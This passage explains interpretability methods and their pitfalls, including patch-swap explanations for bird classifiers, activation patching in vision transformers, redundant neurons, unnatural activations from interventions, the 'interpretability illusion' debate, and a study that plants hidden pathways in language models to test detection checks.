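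where *m_p* is 1 if the method has replaced that position and 0 otherwise, and π(*p*) is the position in *y* that the replacement comes from.

The prediction changed after an average of 7.4 swaps when the researchers chose the second species at random, and 5.3 when they chose a similar one. In 97% of cases, the swapped regions were on the birds rather than in the background. The most important position in *x* stayed the same 78% of the time when they used different pictures of the same second species, but only 42% of the time when they changed the second species. The regions that matter to the classifier therefore depend on the second species.

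Some swaps were hard to understand, such as one that replaced a bird's head with another bird's long legs. The method picks the most effective of 2,401 swaps at each step, and that swap need not correspond to anything the classifier normally does. Repeating the experiment with random swaps would show how much of the effect comes from this search.

Later methods are designed to match corresponding parts. *Making Heads or Tails* (2022) takes regions from several pictures and prioritises swaps between similar parts. *Semantic Prioritization in Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (Zhang, Yin and Lee, 2025) also limits the swaps to the object. In its comparison on birds with VGG-16, the original method swapped the same body part only 8.3% of the time and needed 5.5 swaps. *Making Heads or Tails* reached 35.3% with 3.9 swaps, and the 2025 method reached 36.5% with 3.8.

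These explanations are easier to read, but limiting the swaps to the object can hide a mistake by the classifier. If the classifier recognised ducks by the water around them, a method that can't swap the water would have to explain the prediction using some part of the duck.

### Patching vision transformers

In a vision transformer, the same object in two images can have different activations, because each patch's vector also contains information from other patches. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, showed this with a transformer trained to count black shapes. They compared a picture of two shapes with a copy that had one shape removed.

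Copying the extra shape's vector into the one-shape picture changed the prediction from 1 to 2, but only in early layers. In the middle layers, copying the vector of the shape present in both pictures from the two-shape picture into the one-shape picture changed the prediction from 1 to 2, and copying it in the opposite direction changed the prediction from 2 to 1. The shape was identical and in the same place in both pictures, so its vector must have carried information about the rest of the picture.

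They also trained probes, simple classifiers that predict the number of shapes from a single vector. In the last layers, probes on the shapes' vectors were over 90% accurate, but copying these vectors no longer affected the network's prediction. The class token contained the number by the middle layers, but copying it only changed the prediction in the final layers. Being able to read information from an activation therefore doesn't show that the network uses it there.

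The experiment covered only one network, simple drawings and 20 image pairs. The middle-layer vectors did not contain an exact count. Copying the rectangle's vector from a picture of four shapes into a picture of only the rectangle changed the prediction from 1 to 2, not to 4.

Copying activations at the wrong positions can also make an image seem to have little effect on a network's output. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) compares vision-language models' responses to, for example, a yellow banana and a blue one. Copying activations only at the last text position, a common method for language models, left 90% to 98% of answers unchanged, but copying them at every position gave very different results. Copying only the text positions changed at most 2% of answers in any of the nine models, so most of the relevant information was in the image positions.

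### Other neurons can compensate

Removing a neuron may have little effect because another neuron has the same function. Suppose two water neurons each output 4 for a lake, and the classifier predicts "lake" if their sum is above 3. The prediction changes only if both neurons are removed. Researchers can partly avoid this problem by recording scores as well as predictions, since removing one neuron lowers the sum from 8 to 4. They can also remove similar neurons together.

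Compensation is harder to detect when the network switches to a route it doesn't normally use. Salazar and colleagues found that vision-language models recognising objects normally read the answer directly from the image positions. Copying activations at the question's words had no effect. But when the researchers blocked the direct route, information from the image reached the answer through those words, and the models still did the task. The blocking experiment alone would have suggested that the direct route was unimportant, because it tested only whether the models could manage without it. The copying experiment was needed to show which route they normally used.

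### Interventions can create unnatural activations

An intervention can also have a large effect because it puts the network in a state that no image produces. Morcos and colleagues found that fixing neurons at their average activation did more damage than setting them to zero. A neuron's average activation isn't necessarily a typical value. For example, a neuron that outputs 0 for nine images and 10 for a tenth has an average of 1, which it doesn't output for any of them.

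An activation copied from a real image is a realistic value for that neuron, but it can still be unrealistic in combination with the other neurons' activations. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) calls a departure from realistic activations harmless if it has no effect on later layers, and "pernicious" if it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive for ordinary inputs but can influence the output.

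Copying along a direction can do this even when the result looks right. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate the problem with a network that has three neurons and no rectifier. An input *x* produces activations (*x*, 0, *x*), and the network outputs twice neuron 2 plus neuron 3, so the output equals *x*. Neuron 1 cannot affect the output, and neuron 2 is zero for every input, so neuron 3 alone determines the output.

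Suppose we run the network on input 1 and copy in activations from a run on input 5. Copying neuron 3 changes (1, 0, 1) to (1, 0, 5), and the output becomes 5, as expected. Copying along the direction that combines neurons 1 and 2 equally gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is again 5 (2 × 2 + 1). This happens because neuron 1 differs between the inputs, and copying along the shared direction transfers part of that difference to neuron 2, which does affect the output. We could conclude from the correct output that the network stores its input in neurons 1 and 2.

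Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2, a language model, when it chose between two names. They trained a direction so that copying activations along it would change the model's choice. Copying along this direction reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%, while copying the entire layer slightly increased it. After they removed the part of the direction that could not affect the layer's output, the reduction was only 13.5%. They treat this loss of effect as a sign that the direction is misleading.

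Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the same check rejects neuron 3 in the small network, where copying along what remains of neuron 3's direction gives 1.8 instead of 5. But this calculation doesn't rescale the shortened direction to length 1, as the formula for copying requires. Without rescaling, the misleading direction would give 2.6. If we rescale both, both give 5. Neither version of the check identifies the misleading direction, because only one combination of the three neurons affects the output.

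Wu and colleagues also reject the word "illusion", because they regard such effects as facts about how the network represents information. They consider the GPT-2 evidence weak because copying changed the model's choice in at most 4.2% of cases. Makelov and colleagues anticipate this objection, arguing that several parts of a network may contribute to a choice, so one part can matter even if it can't change the choice alone. Even if Wu and colleagues are right about the name, a changed output doesn't show that the network normally uses the copied direction.

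### Detecting hidden pathways

In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models to test whether researchers could detect them. The pathways were inactive for all ordinary test sentences, so switching them off after an intervention showed whether the intervention's success depended on them.

An obvious check is to measure how far the changed activations are from ordinary ones. On a task of choosing "he" or "she", two common distance measures did worse than guessing at telling genuine successes from those that depended on a planted pathway. The successes that depended on the planted pathway tended to be closer to ordinary activations.

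Checking the later layers worked better. Liu and Chen limited each neuron in those layers to its range in ordinary runs with the same answer, then measured how much of the model's preference for that answer disappeared. When the pathway pushed individual neurons outside their usual range, this measure ranked a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a genuine one 82% to 100% of the time. The figure fell to between 39% and 70% in the three larger models when every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual.

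The risk was greatest for directions trained to change the output. On the "he" or "she" task, 81% to 100% of these directions' successes depended mainly on planted pathways when the pathways pushed neurons out of range. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions showed signs of the problem. In an unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did on one task, but only when the researchers excluded the direction that normally carried the information. The rates may differ in image classifiers, but the check on later layers would work the same way.

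### What positive and negative results justify

One can copy the water neuron's activation from lake pictures into field pictures, and from field pictures into lake pictures. If the first raises the lake score and the second lowers it on new photographs, and copying other neurons' activations has less effect, this is good evidence that the classifier uses the neuron in those photographs. The evidence is stronger if the activations of later neurons stay within their usual ranges and combinations.

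A positive result does not identify what the neuron responds to, because copying an activation of 4 has the same effect whether water or reflections produced it. The result also does not show that the neuron is necessary to the classifier, since other neurons may be able to replace it.

A negative result shows only that this change, at this layer and position, had no measurable effect on the score for these images. It is stronger evidence that the classifier doesn't use the pattern if copying the whole layer gives a recovery of 1 and removing similar neurons together also has no effect. The pattern could still affect the score through another layer, so researchers should test the other layers before concluding that the classifier ignores it.
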